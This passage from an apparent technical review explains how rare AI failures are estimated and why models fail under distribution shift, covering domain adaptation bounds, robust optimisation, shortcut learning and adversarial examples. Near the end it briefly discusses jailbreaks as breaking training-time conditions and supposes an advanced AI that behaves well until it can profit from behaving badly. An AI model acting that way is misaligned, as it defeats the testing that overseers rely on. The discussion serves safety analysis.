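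Researchers also tried a method that doesn't require finding any failures. It records the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes just before choosing an answer, and splits each set into two parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the failure. The method is valid only if the two parts are independent.

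Importance sampling was the more accurate of the two, and both were more accurate than ordinary random sampling. But importance sampling requires the tester to calculate how probable any input is. Wu and Hilton could do this because they had designed the inputs, but nobody can do it for the questions people ask a chatbot. Importance sampling also requires the search to find some failures, and if it finds none, the estimated failure rate is zero.

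Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that such zeros were common for the rarest outputs, and that the pairing method tended to overestimate because the two parts are not independent. They also objected that Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates, before scoring them, with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A tester in practice wouldn't know those probabilities, so the published accuracy is probably better than a tester would get.

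Parulekar and Liu proposed a method that breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. If a failure requires passing nine thresholds in turn, and a tenth of the samples that reach each threshold pass it, the failure's probability is one in a billion, but the tester only has to estimate probabilities of one in ten. At each stage the method discards samples below the threshold, copies the others and varies the copies slightly. The method assumes that a fitted formula describes the model's activations well, and any mismatch biases the result.

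Which method is best depends on which errors matter more. When overestimates and underestimates counted about the same, the new method did better than the pairing method on two of the three models and about equally well on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the pairing method could do better because it tends to overestimate. The scale Wu and Hilton used, for example, penalizes an estimate ten times too low by 6.7 and one ten times too high by only 1.4. A safety auditor might well prefer that scale, but it can reward a method for being biased in the safer direction.

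### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Jones and colleagues used a different approach, which also works on large models. A model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that has never produced a harmful answer may still have a small chance of producing one. The researchers measured this chance for each query in a test set and looked at how it rose among the riskiest queries.

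In an invented example, the worst query in 100 produces a harmful answer once in 10⁸ tries, and the worst in 1,000 does so once in 10⁴. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst in 10,000 will produce a harmful answer once in 100 tries, and the worst in 100,000 once in ten. Developers could then predict this risk at 100,000 queries after testing only 1,000, without seeing any harmful answers.

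Jones and colleagues gave each query the score −ln(−ln *p*), where *p* is its chance of producing the harmful answer. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, suggests that for many distributions the top scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

The researchers tested the forecasts on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Anthropic models from 2024. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 test queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. Some of the other forecasts were far off, which brought the average error across all settings to a factor of about 50.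 Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind, and these were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

Those tests mostly measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which is easy to calculate. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for key words. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether at least one query would succeed more than half the time.

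The method assumes that the straight line continues beyond the data. With only ten points to fit, one unusual query can tilt the line, and the test set may be too small to show how the worst queries behave. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating over six orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues never checked a forecast over more than three, because generating millions or billions of queries would have cost too much.

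They also assumed that queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries, and did not study what happens when the distributions differ. Attackers change their questions once they learn what a model refuses, and users find new tasks for it. The method therefore needs fewer tests but still has the second limitation of the rule of three.

### How far deep networks fall short of safety standards

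Engineers in older industries express the reliability they need as safety integrity levels, which are roughly tolerable rates of failure. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) compared these levels with the performance of deep neural networks. The levels below come from IEC 61508, a standard that many industries use. The last column applies the rule of three to the hourly rates.

| Level | Failures per hour | Failures per use, for systems in occasional use | Failure-free running time needed to show the hourly rate |
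|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 34 years |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 | 340 years |
| 3 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 3,400 years |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 34,000 years |

The best ImageNet classifiers of 2020 included the right answer among their top five guesses, at best, a little under 99% of the time. That meets only level 1 for occasional use. Continuous use is much more demanding. A classifier that processes ten images a second and is right 98% of the time makes 720 errors an hour. Lohn calculated that it would need an accuracy of 99.999997% to reach even the lowest aviation level, one failure in 1,000 hours. The lowest level for cars is a thousand times stricter. He concluded that reliability was a more immediate problem for AI than testing, because ordinary tests were enough to show that these networks fell far short.

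Lohn acknowledged that the comparison is harsh in one respect. The levels apply to whole functions, such as braking, and a function can be more reliable than its parts. Engineers can combine independent components, let a person intervene or restrict where the system operates. A car that misreads one image of a pedestrian usually has many more chances to recognize the pedestrian before it needs to brake.

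Driverless cars have since shown how much this can achieve. At an average of 25 miles per hour, three serious crashes in 271.3 million miles is about one in 3.6 million hours, better than the one in a million hours of the lowest automotive level. The comparison is rough because the levels count dangerous failures whether or not they end in a crash, and because the developers chose which roads the cars drove on.

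Lohn thought the more important task was to reach such rates in the conditions of actual use, which usually differ from the test data. A system that detects unfamiliar inputs can hand control to a person, but this helps less as systems become more automated and nobody is ready to take over. Knowing that an input is unfamiliar also isn't enough to predict how the system will respond to it.

### What the expense does to research

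Researchers understand why rare failures are hard to count. Developers can calculate in advance exactly how many tests they need, and for a fixed system in fixed conditions, the remedy is to run more of them. A thousand random tests without a failure cannot establish a failure rate of one in a million unless testers add assumptions about the model. Researchers know less about which assumptions are safe. Each estimation method replaces tests with an assumption about a model's activations or the shape of its tail, and researchers have checked those assumptions only where it was practical to measure the true failure rate.

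The same arithmetic makes research on rare failures expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new method raises accuracy from 90% to 91%, a researcher needs about 10,600 test examples for each model. To have the same chance of detecting that a method halves a failure rate of one in 100,000, they need about 3.7 million for each model, or 350 times as many. At one cent per test, the first comparison would cost about $200 and the second about $74,000. A doctoral student choosing between the two projects therefore has a reason to prefer the first, regardless of whether companies would pay for the result.

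Published studies show how the computation required affects what researchers attempt, but not how many people chose another subject. Wu and Hilton needed about 100 billion model runs to get their ground-truth values, which is feasible only with tiny models. Almost two years later, Parulekar and Liu still used small models.

Companies that already have many users have plenty of trials, but they have to recognise the failures among them. A system that answers a billion queries a day gets through 3 million in about four minutes, and by the time its developer recognises a failure, it has already reached a user. Outside researchers usually can't see those queries, so they have to pay for their own tests.

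## What theory explains and what it leaves open

Test results on one distribution carry over to another only if something connects the two, no matter how many tests the model passes. Theorists have worked out quite precisely what that connection must be, and have proved that developers often can't check for it. They can also explain well why models learn cues that later fail, but their explanations of adversarial examples are less settled.

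### A bound on error after a shift

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known guarantee. It covers tasks with two possible answers, where the developer picks one model from a fixed class, such as all the possible settings of one network design. For every model in the class,

error after the shift ≤ error before the shift + *D* + *λ*

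*D* measures the distance between the two distributions using only the inputs. Any two models in the class disagree on some fraction of the old inputs and some fraction of the new ones. *D* is the largest difference between those two fractions across all pairs of models.

*λ* is the smallest total, across all models in the class, of a model's error before the shift plus its error after the shift. A small *λ* means that a single model could do well in both settings.

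Suppose a diagnostic model errs on 5% of patients at the hospital that supplied its training data. At a new hospital, the rate at which any two models disagree changes by at most 15 points, so *D* is 15%. The best single model for both hospitals errs on 2% of the old patients and 4% of the new ones, so *λ* is 6%. The diagnostic model then errs on at most 5% + 15% + 6%, or 26%, of the new patients.

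The same numbers illustrate the proof. The diagnostic model misdiagnoses 5% of patients at the old hospital and the best joint model misdiagnoses 2%, so the two disagree on at most 7%. At the new hospital, their disagreement rate is at most 15 percentage points higher, or 22%. The joint model misdiagnoses 4% of patients there, so the diagnostic model misdiagnoses at most 26%.

This is only an upper limit. The diagnostic model could err on anywhere from 1% to 26% of the new patients. The minimum is 1% because no model has a combined error below 6%.

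Developers can estimate *D* without labels by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If no suitable classifier does better than guessing, *D* is close to 0. But the estimate comes from a sample, so Ben-David and colleagues add a correction:

4 × √[ (2*d* ln(2*m*) + ln(2/*δ*)) / *m* ]

Here *m* is the number of unlabelled examples from each distribution, *δ* is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails, and *d* is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its models can label in every possible way. If *d* is 10 and *δ* is 5%, reducing the correction to 10 points takes about 440,000 examples from each hospital. If *d* is a million, which is still modest for a modern network, it takes more than 80 billion.

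### The term nobody can check

More unlabelled data would shrink that correction, but *λ* would remain unknown because it includes the joint model's error after the shift. Measuring that error requires correct labels for the new inputs, and a developer who had those could test the model directly. With 300 labelled patients from the new hospital, a measured error of 10% would be accurate to within about 3.4 percentage points.

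Without labels, a small *D* can be misleading. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives an example with points evenly spaced along a line. The training data are the odd-numbered points, for which the right answer is always 0, and the new data are the even-numbered points, for which it is always 1. Each model in the class cuts the line at one place and gives one answer on each side of the cut.

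Any stretch of the line contains almost as many odd points as even ones, so *D* is nearly 0. A model that answers 0 everywhere makes no errors in training but is wrong about every new point. *λ* is close to 100%, but the developer cannot tell this from the unlabelled points. The developer would see the same data if the right answer for the even points were 0, and the model would then make no errors.

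Ben-David and colleagues expected *λ* to be small in the cases that matter most for this kind of method. For example, email users mostly agree on what counts as spam, so one filter should be able to suit both old and new users. That judgement is reasonable, but it rests on knowledge about people that no amount of unlabelled email could provide.

### What no algorithm can do

A better algorithm can't remove the difficulty. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) examines three assumptions: the old and new inputs look alike, some model does well on both, and every input keeps the same right answer (covariate shift). It proves that under covariate shift and only one of the other two assumptions, there are tasks on which any algorithm without labels from the new distribution has at least a 50% chance of being wrong at least half the time.

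Their paper also shows that reweighting, a popular remedy, can backfire. Reweighting gives extra weight to the training examples that most resemble the new inputs. In an example adapted from the survey, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The right answer is 1 for inputs up to 0.7, 0 for those between 0.7 and 0.9, and 1 for those above 0.9. Each model answers 1 below a cut-off and 0 above it. Ordinary training puts the cut-off at 0.7, which gives wrong answers only for the top tenth of the inputs.

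If all the new inputs lie above 0.9, the ordinary model gets every one wrong. Reweighting concentrates the weight on the training examples above 0.9, which moves the cut-off to 1 and makes the model right on every new input. If the right answer above 0.9 instead changes to 0 after the shift, the developer's data are the same, but the ordinary model is always right and the reweighted model is always wrong.

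*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) proves that a developer can need a lot of data even under very favourable conditions. Suppose all the new inputs have the same right answer, which the developer knows is either 0 or 1, and every new input is at least half as common in training as in use. One labelled example from the new distribution would show which answer is right. Without one, the number of examples needed grows with the square root of the number of possible inputs. If there are a trillion possible inputs, and the developer accepts a 10% chance of an error rate above 10%, the survey's version of the formula requires about 775,000 examples. Most of them can be unlabelled examples from the new distribution, which are often cheap.

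*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (2026) proves that more training data does not help with inputs that never occur in training. If two rules agree on every training input, they produce identical training samples, so no algorithm can tell them apart at any sample size.

Some methods try to make the old and new inputs look alike by training a network whose internal features hide which distribution an input came from. This lowers *D* but can raise *λ*. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) constructs a case where old inputs lie between −1 and 0, with answer 1 in the upper half, and new inputs lie between 1 and 2, with answer 1 in the lower half. A model that answers 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 is right about every old and new input.

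Moving both sets of inputs onto the interval from 0 to 1 makes their distributions match perfectly, but the old answer at every point is then the opposite of the new one. Any model's error rates before and after the shift therefore add up to 100%, so a model that errs 5% of the time before the shift will err 95% of the time after it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes more generally that making inputs look similar can't create labels where the training data have none.

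### Recent guarantees

The bound can also be far too pessimistic. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) considered a network trained to tell cats from dogs on photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. If that pixel is yellow in new photographs, a classifier can separate old from new perfectly, so *D* can reach its maximum. Yet nobody expects a real network to fail because of one pixel. They wrote that the bound's condition seems "virtually never" to hold in the cases people care about.

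The training data alone do not rule out failure on new data. Suppose one pixel is yellow in every new photograph but in none of the training photographs. A rule that swaps cats and dogs whenever that pixel is yellow would fit all the training photographs and be wrong about all the new ones. To exclude it, Aaronson and colleagues assumed that the true rule and the learned rule each depend on only a few features, and that those features keep roughly the same distribution. All other features may change arbitrarily. The swapping rule needs one more feature than the plain rule, so a limit on the number of features can rule it out. The number of training examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features to search through, so searching a million features takes twice as many examples as searching a thousand.

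*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) presents a training objective that removes the first term of the bound. If the other two terms stayed the same, the guarantee for the new hospital would improve from 26% to 21%. The algorithm can also refuse to return a model when the new inputs look too different. But *λ* remains, because no method can avoid it in the worst case.

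Stavropoulos also describes the problem as very hard to define formally. The difference between two distributions can be defined in one line, but theorists disagree about what a good solution must achieve, and results for the same setting sometimes cannot be compared. Distribution shift is therefore less fully formalized than its short definition suggests.

### Training for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces the average in ERM with a worst case. The developer chooses a set 𝒬 of distributions that the model might meet, and trains the model *f* to

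minimise, over *f*, the maximum, over *Q* in 𝒬, of the average loss of *f* on *Q*

If the set of distributions contains only the training distribution, training for the worst case is the same as ordinary training. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) notes that if the set contains every possible distribution of inputs, the model has to be right about every input, because the worst distribution may contain only inputs the model gets wrong. Any useful set lies between these extremes.

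The choice of set can change which improvement DRO leads developers to make. In the driver-assistance example, they could either fix the rare ambulance scenes or raise accuracy on ordinary scenes from 99% to 99.2%. Ambulance scenes make up 0.1% of the test, and fixing them is better once they make up more than about 0.2% of the total. If the set allows their share to reach 0.15%, DRO leads developers to improve ordinary scenes, as the average score does. If it allows 20%, DRO leads them to fix the ambulance scenes. The test data doesn't show which limit is right, so someone has to know about the hospital to choose it.

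A common choice is the set of all distributions within some distance of the training distribution, where the adversary may only change how much weight each example gets. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that this achieves almost nothing for error rates. If the adversary may at most double the weight of any example, a model with 7% errors has a worst case of 14%, and one with 10% errors has a worst case of 20%. The adversary puts as much weight as possible on the errors, whichever they are, so the ordinary and worst-case error rates rank the models in the same order.

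Sets of this kind also exclude inputs that never occurred in training. Other sets let the adversary change the inputs, but *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) points out that these can contain many invalid distributions. Developers often make the set large enough to contain the true distribution with high probability. According to *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), they may then have to guard against dangers that the data give no evidence of, and so make worse decisions. A set that is too small gives no protection, and *Local-discrepancy ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2026) treats the balance between too large and too small as a central design problem. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) calls the design of practically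 meaningful sets an open challenge.

The most practical answer so far relies on human knowledge. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) divided the training data into groups that they expected to cause trouble, and let the set contain every mixture of those groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the losses on the groups, so it can't exceed the loss on the worst group, and DRO only has to minimise that loss.

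Large networks complicate this because they can fit every training example. When the loss is close to zero in every group, the average and worst-case losses are both near their minimum, so DRO has little left to improve. The worst-case objective made little difference until Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early or penalised large weights. Even then, the method protects only against changes in the mix of labelled groups.

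### Two cues

An invented example shows why ordinary training so often picks up a cue that later fails. A model has to tell cows from camels in photographs, half of which show cows and half camels. It can use the animal's shape or the background, answering "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand. The training photographs come in equal numbers from two places.

| Cue | Right in place 1 | Right in place 2 | Training average | Right after the shift |
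|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Background | 97% | 89% | 93% | 10% |

A learner that can use only one cue and minimises average error will choose the background, which is right 93% of the time. It also scores 93% on an i.i.d. test. After the shift, its accuracy falls to 10%, while a model that used shape would still be right 90% of the time.

Letting the learner use both cues doesn't help. When the cues agree, it doesn't matter which one the model follows. When they conflict, the background is more often right in the training data, assuming the cues err independently. A learner that minimises errors will therefore always follow the background and give the same answers as before.

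The learner is right by its own standard, since the background is the best guide to the data it was given. If all the photographs came from one place, or nobody recorded where each came from, the developer would see only that the background is right 93% of the time and the other cue 90%. Those figures are consistent with the background staying reliable and with it failing. Only the drop from 97% to 89% suggests that how reliable the background is depends on the place.

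The sparsity assumption of Aaronson and colleagues doesn't separate these cues either, because each rule uses only one. Reweighting errors, as in the sets Hu and colleagues analysed, also favours the background, whose worst-case error is 14%, against 20% for shape. DRO over the two places does choose shape, but only by one percentage point, because the background's worst accuracy is 89%. If the background had been right 91% of the time in place 2, it would have beaten shape in both places, and DRO would have chosen it.

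Robert Geirhos and colleagues named the general pattern in a 2020 paper, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. A shortcut is a rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. Sagawa and colleagues built a dataset containing a shortcut by pasting birds onto backgrounds, so that waterbirds usually appeared over water and landbirds over land. A standard network classified 97.3% of the test images correctly overall, but only 60.0% of those in its worst group. Just 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land, so a model that misclassified all of them would have lost little more than one percentage point of training accuracy.

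*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states a theorem that ERM will use spurious cues unless the training data contain none. The harm depends on how strong the cues are and what the model has to produce. If the background were right only 85% of the time in training, a learner that minimises errors would follow shape whenever the two disagreed, and the shift would not make its answers less accurate. Its stated confidence would still be wrong, because it would count a matching background as extra evidence.

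### Underspecification

A model can fail even when the wrong cue doesn't give it a lower average error. If two cues work equally well in training, which one the model uses depends on accidents such as the random numbers used to start training. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called this underspecification in a 2020 paper.

One of their examples is a standard epidemic model, in which early growth depends only on the difference between the rate at which patients infect others and the rate at which they recover. Rates of 0.3 and 0.1 a day give the same early curve as rates of 0.6 and 0.4, because cases grow by about 20% a day in both. But each patient infects three others on average in the first case and 1.5 in the second, so without countermeasures about 94% of the population would eventually catch the disease in the first case and 58% in the second. Data from the first weeks of the epidemic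 can't determine which will happen.

D'Amour and colleagues also trained 50 copies of an ImageNet network that differed only in their random seed. The standard deviation of the copies' accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on the ordinary test but more than 2 points on heavily pixelated images. A developer who chose among them by ordinary test score would in effect be choosing their behaviour on pixelated images at random.

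Shortcuts and underspecification call for different remedies. In the cow example, ordinary training prefers the wrong cue, so a developer has to change the objective or the data. When two rules have the same average accuracy, any extra test that separates them lets the developer discard the worse one without lowering that accuracy, but the developer still has to think of the right test. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests a theoretical way to tell whether the algorithm or the data is at fault, by comparing the algorithm with an idealised general-purpose predictor. If that predictor avoids the mistake, a better algorithm may help. If it makes the same mistake, people must be using knowledge that the data don't contain, and developers have to find a way to supply it.

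### Learning what stays the same

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, tries to use the differences between training places. It splits a model into a part *Φ* that extracts features from the input and a predictor *w* that turns those features into an answer. IRM minimises the total error over all the training places, but only allows features for which the same *w* is the best predictor in every place.

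In the cow example, the best prediction from grass is a 97% chance of a cow in place 1 and an 89% chance in place 2. These differ, so IRM rejects the background. The best prediction from shape is a 90% chance in both places, so IRM accepts shape. The test works only if the model predicts probabilities. If it had to answer just "cow" or "camel", the best answer from grass would be "cow" in both places, and IRM would accept the background.

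Later work found serious weaknesses:

- The training places may not differ in the right way. If the background happened to be right 93% of the time in both places, IRM would accept it and prefer it to shape.
- There may be too few places. Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues proved in 2020 that, for linear models, the number of places has to exceed the number of independent ways in which the unstable cues can vary. Otherwise a predictor that uses only unstable cues can satisfy the condition and have a lower error than the stable one.
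- For more flexible models, they showed that a predictor can look almost perfectly invariant in training and still behave like an ordinary one on new inputs that are sufficiently different.
- The ideal condition is too hard to compute, so developers use an approximation. Pritish Kamath and colleagues showed in 2021 that the approximation can choose an unstable cue on very simple problems, and can even do worse than ordinary training.

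Small samples add to the difficulty. With 100 photographs from each place, a cue that is truly right 90% of the time in both will appear to differ in accuracy by eight points or more about 8% of the time. Of 1,000 cues whose accuracy really changes from 97% to 89%, a few dozen will by chance show a difference of two points or less, so a method that searches for cues that look stable will find those too.

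The idea behind invariant risk minimization (IRM) is sound, since differences between the places where data was collected contain information that pooling the data throws away. But IRM replaces the assumption that the future will resemble the past with the assumption that future places will differ in the same ways past ones did. Experiments are needed to show whether the methods used in practice beat ordinary training.

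### Explanations of adversarial examples

Researchers have offered several explanations of why the tiny changes in adversarial examples are enough to fool a network.

In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to local linearity. Over small distances, a network's output behaves roughly like a weighted sum of its inputs. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours contains 150,528 numbers. If an attacker changes each number by a tiny amount, up or down according to the sign of its weight, the effects all add up, while random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If the weights are similar in size, the attacker's change moves the output about 388 times (the square root of 150,528) as far as a typical random one.

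If this explanation is right, changing an image by one step in the most damaging direction should usually fool a network, and the same altered image should fool other networks that have learned similar weights. Both predictions held for ordinary networks. But training on one-step attacks often left networks open to attacks that take several smaller steps, so networks aren't linear enough for the explanation to be complete. The explanation also doesn't cover why networks give weight to faint patterns.

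Andrew Ilyas and colleagues answered that question in 2019. They argued that the faint patterns do help to predict the label, even though people don't notice them and a small change can reverse them. To test this, they altered photographs slightly until a network misclassified them, then gave them the wrong labels. A photograph of a dog, for example, might be altered until the network classified it as a cat, then labelled "cat". They did this for the whole CIFAR-10 training set, choosing the new labels at random, and trained a new network on the result. Almost all the labels look wrong to a person, but the new network classified about 63% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It could have learned to do this only from the faint patterns.

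In his notes *Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2018, since updated), the statistician Cosma Shalizi is convinced that Ilyas and colleagues identified fragile features that work on the original data, but less convinced by their claim to have produced networks that use only robust ones. Preetum Nakkiran showed in 2019 that one can construct adversarial examples that don't contain such fragile but useful features, so these features explain many adversarial examples but not all.

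If fragile features are useful, giving them up should cost accuracy. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues (2019) proved this for an artificial task. One cue is right 95% of the time and hard to alter. Thousands of others are each almost useless, but their average is right more than 99% of the time. An attacker can reverse every weak cue with a change much smaller than its natural variation. They proved that a model whose ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − *δ* can have an accuracy under attack of at most

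*δ* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the reliability of the strong cue. With *p* at 95%, a model that is right 99% of the time on ordinary inputs can be right at most 19% of the time under attack. A model that uses only the strong cue gets 95% in both cases. More data would not remove the trade-off.

Training against attacks has often lowered ordinary accuracy, as this theory predicts. But Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues found in 2020 that real image datasets differ from the artificial task. In CIFAR-10, any two training photographs with different labels differ by at least 0.21 in some colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the standard attack may change each value by only about 0.03. A classifier could therefore be both accurate and robust on these images, as people seem to be. For small changes to photographs, the loss of accuracy probably comes from limited data and imperfect training methods.

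Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues (2018) attributed the difficulty of robustness to a lack of data. In a simple statistical model, they showed that a classifier might need only one example to become accurate, but to become robust it needs a number that grows roughly with the square root of the input's dimension. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 numbers each, that square root is about 55, though the theory doesn't give the exact factor. Their result predicts that robust accuracy should improve with more data after ordinary accuracy has levelled off. Yair Carmon and colleagues supported this in 2019 by improving robustness with extra images that had no human labels.

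Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke (2021) linked robustness to model size. A model needs only about *n* parameters, its adjustable numbers, to fit *n* noisy examples of dimension *d*, but it needs about *n* × *d* to fit them smoothly, so that small changes in the input have small effects. With *p* parameters, its steepest slope is at least roughly √(*nd*/*p*). For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, *n* × *d* is about 154 million, and a model with a hundredth as many parameters has a lower bound about ten times as high. This fits the finding that larger networks gain more from training against attacks. But size is only a necessary condition for smoothness in this theory, and large networks with ordinary training still have adversarial examples.

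| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Local linearity | One-step attacks work and carry over to other networks | Held, but curing one-step attacks didn't cure the problem |
| Useful but fragile features | A network can learn real categories from the altered patterns alone | Held, though some adversarial examples carry no such patterns |
| Unavoidable trade-off | Robust models lose accuracy, even with unlimited data | Losses are common, but real photographs don't seem to make them unavoidable |
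| Too little data | More examples improve robustness after ordinary accuracy levels off | Held, including for unlabelled images |
| Models too small | Smooth fitting needs many more parameters | Size helps, but isn't enough without a suitable training method |

These explanations are largely compatible. Linearity explains how tiny changes add up, fragile features explain what the network responds to, and the results on data and model size explain why learning better features requires so much of both.

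Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis proposed in 2025 that superposition may be a deeper cause of this fragility. A network often represents more features than it has internal dimensions, so the features overlap, and changing one disturbs others. In small artificial networks, reducing the overlap made the network more robust, and training for robustness reduced the overlap. In a full-sized image network, they tested only whether training for robustness reduced the overlap, so it remains unclear whether superposition causes the fragility there.

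For language models, *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* attributes the difficulty to ambiguity in the training data. If a condition holds throughout training but not in use, behaviour can be called "saferous" when it is safe while the condition holds and dangerous otherwise. Safe answers in the training data are then equally consistent with safe and saferous behaviour. The paper describes most jailbreaks as ways of breaking such a condition. This ambiguity explains why good behaviour in training can't guarantee good behaviour in use. But the same ambiguity would exist for a model that nobody could jailbreak, so it doesn't predict which jailbreak prompts will work or how many.

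### Whether distribution shift is one problem

Some researchers object that the term "distribution shift" explains very little because it doesn't name a single problem. They argue that no two days of data are alike, and that any failure that appears in use but not in training counts as a shift almost by definition.

The theory supports much of this objection. A shift causes failure when the model relies on something that has changed, and that depends on the model as well as the data. Neither the existence of a shift nor its size is enough to predict a failure. One yellow pixel makes two distributions completely different but does no harm, while the odd and even points are almost indistinguishable and the model fails on all of them.

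The term "distribution shift" is still useful for describing conditions in which i.i.d. tests are no longer evidence of how well a model will perform. It covers several problems, and developers need different information to solve each one.

| What changes | Example | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs become more common | Ambulances near a hospital | Enough labelled examples of them, and a limit on how common they can become |
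| A cue loses its link to the answer | Cows on sand | Data from places where the link differs, or knowledge of which cue is stable |
| Inputs appear that training never included | A new type of scanner | An assumption about how the rule extends to them, or new labels |
| The right answers change | New diagnostic criteria | New labels |

Even the distinction between covariate and concept shift can be unclear. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* notes that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined when the old and new inputs don't overlap. For example, if a scan could not have occurred before the shift, there is no old answer to compare with the new one.

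Theory is most helpful in the first row, where a limit on how common each input can become also limits the failure rate. In the last row, both the impossibility and the remedy are clear, though the labels needed may be expensive. The middle rows are harder because the developer has to know something about the world that isn't in the training data.

One version of the objection is that an advanced AI system might behave well until it becomes capable enough to benefit from behaving badly, and that the real danger is then its abilities and aims, not the change in its surroundings. This is a fair point about causes, but the new opportunity still belongs in the third row, because tests without it give no direct evidence of what the system would do with it.

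## What experiments on natural shifts have found

Theory puts few limits on what a shift can do to a model's accuracy, so researchers have to measure the effect. Since 2019 they have tested thousands of models on data collected in new places or in new ways. Models that do better on ordinary tests have usually done better on the new data too, and most techniques meant to improve robustness have produced little further improvement on the new data.

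### The rebuilt ImageNet test

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers against the same test sets for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether the classifiers' scores would hold on new images. They built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they collected photographs from Flickr, the original source, uploaded at about the same time as the old ones, and paid online workers to select those that showed a given category. Later studies call this new ImageNet test set ImageNetV2.

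All the models lost accuracy, including these four:

| Test | Model | Original images | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Older method without a deep network | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, the 2012 contest winner | 56.5% | 44.0% |

Chance could explain only a point or so of these losses. The results also count against overfitting to the old test images, a more worrying possibility. Overfitting would have made the newest models, which had benefited from the most tuning, gain least on new images, and Recht and colleagues found the opposite. On CIFAR-10, a model with 90% on the old images scored about 79% on the new ones, and a model with 95% scored about 88%, so a gain of 5 points became a gain of more than 8. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

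Whether the better models were also more robust depends on whether one measures the drop in accuracy or the proportional rise in errors. The best CIFAR-10 model lost 2.9 points of accuracy and the older method lost 12.5. But the best model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the older method's nearly doubled. A company that had planned for the error rate on the original test would have underestimated its errors by a larger factor with the better model.

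Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images must differ from the old ones, and traced much of the difference to the workers' choices. They built three versions of the new ImageNet test, all with correct labels. In the version meant to match the original, an average of 73% of workers had picked each image as an example of its category, and models lost 11.8 points. In the version where the average was 85%, models lost 3.2 points, and in the version where it was 93%, they gained 2.1.

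Logan Engstrom and colleagues showed in 2020 that the match with the original was imperfect. Each percentage was based on the choices of only about ten workers, so some hard images had looked as clear as the originals by luck. After they corrected for this, only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop they measured remained unexplained. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence of a mysterious failure than it first seemed, but still good evidence that a small, unintended change in how people choose images can lower a model's accuracy by many points.

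### Whether robustness techniques help

A technique can raise accuracy under shift just by producing a better classifier. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, wanted to separate that from robustness. They plotted the accuracy of standard ImageNet models under shift against their ordinary accuracy and fitted a trend, which gives the accuracy under shift that one would expect from a model's ordinary score. They then defined

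effective robustness = accuracy under shift − accuracy predicted by the trend

If the trend predicts 60% under shift and a model scores 68%, its effective robustness is 8 points.

A technique can give a model high effective robustness and still make it less accurate under shift. Suppose the same network scored 70% under shift before its developers applied the technique and 68% afterward. If the technique also lowered its ordinary accuracy so much that the trend now predicts only 60%, the network has 8 points of effective robustness but scores 2 points worse under shift than before. Taori and colleagues call this change in accuracy under shift relative robustness, and argue that a useful technique has to score above zero on both measures.

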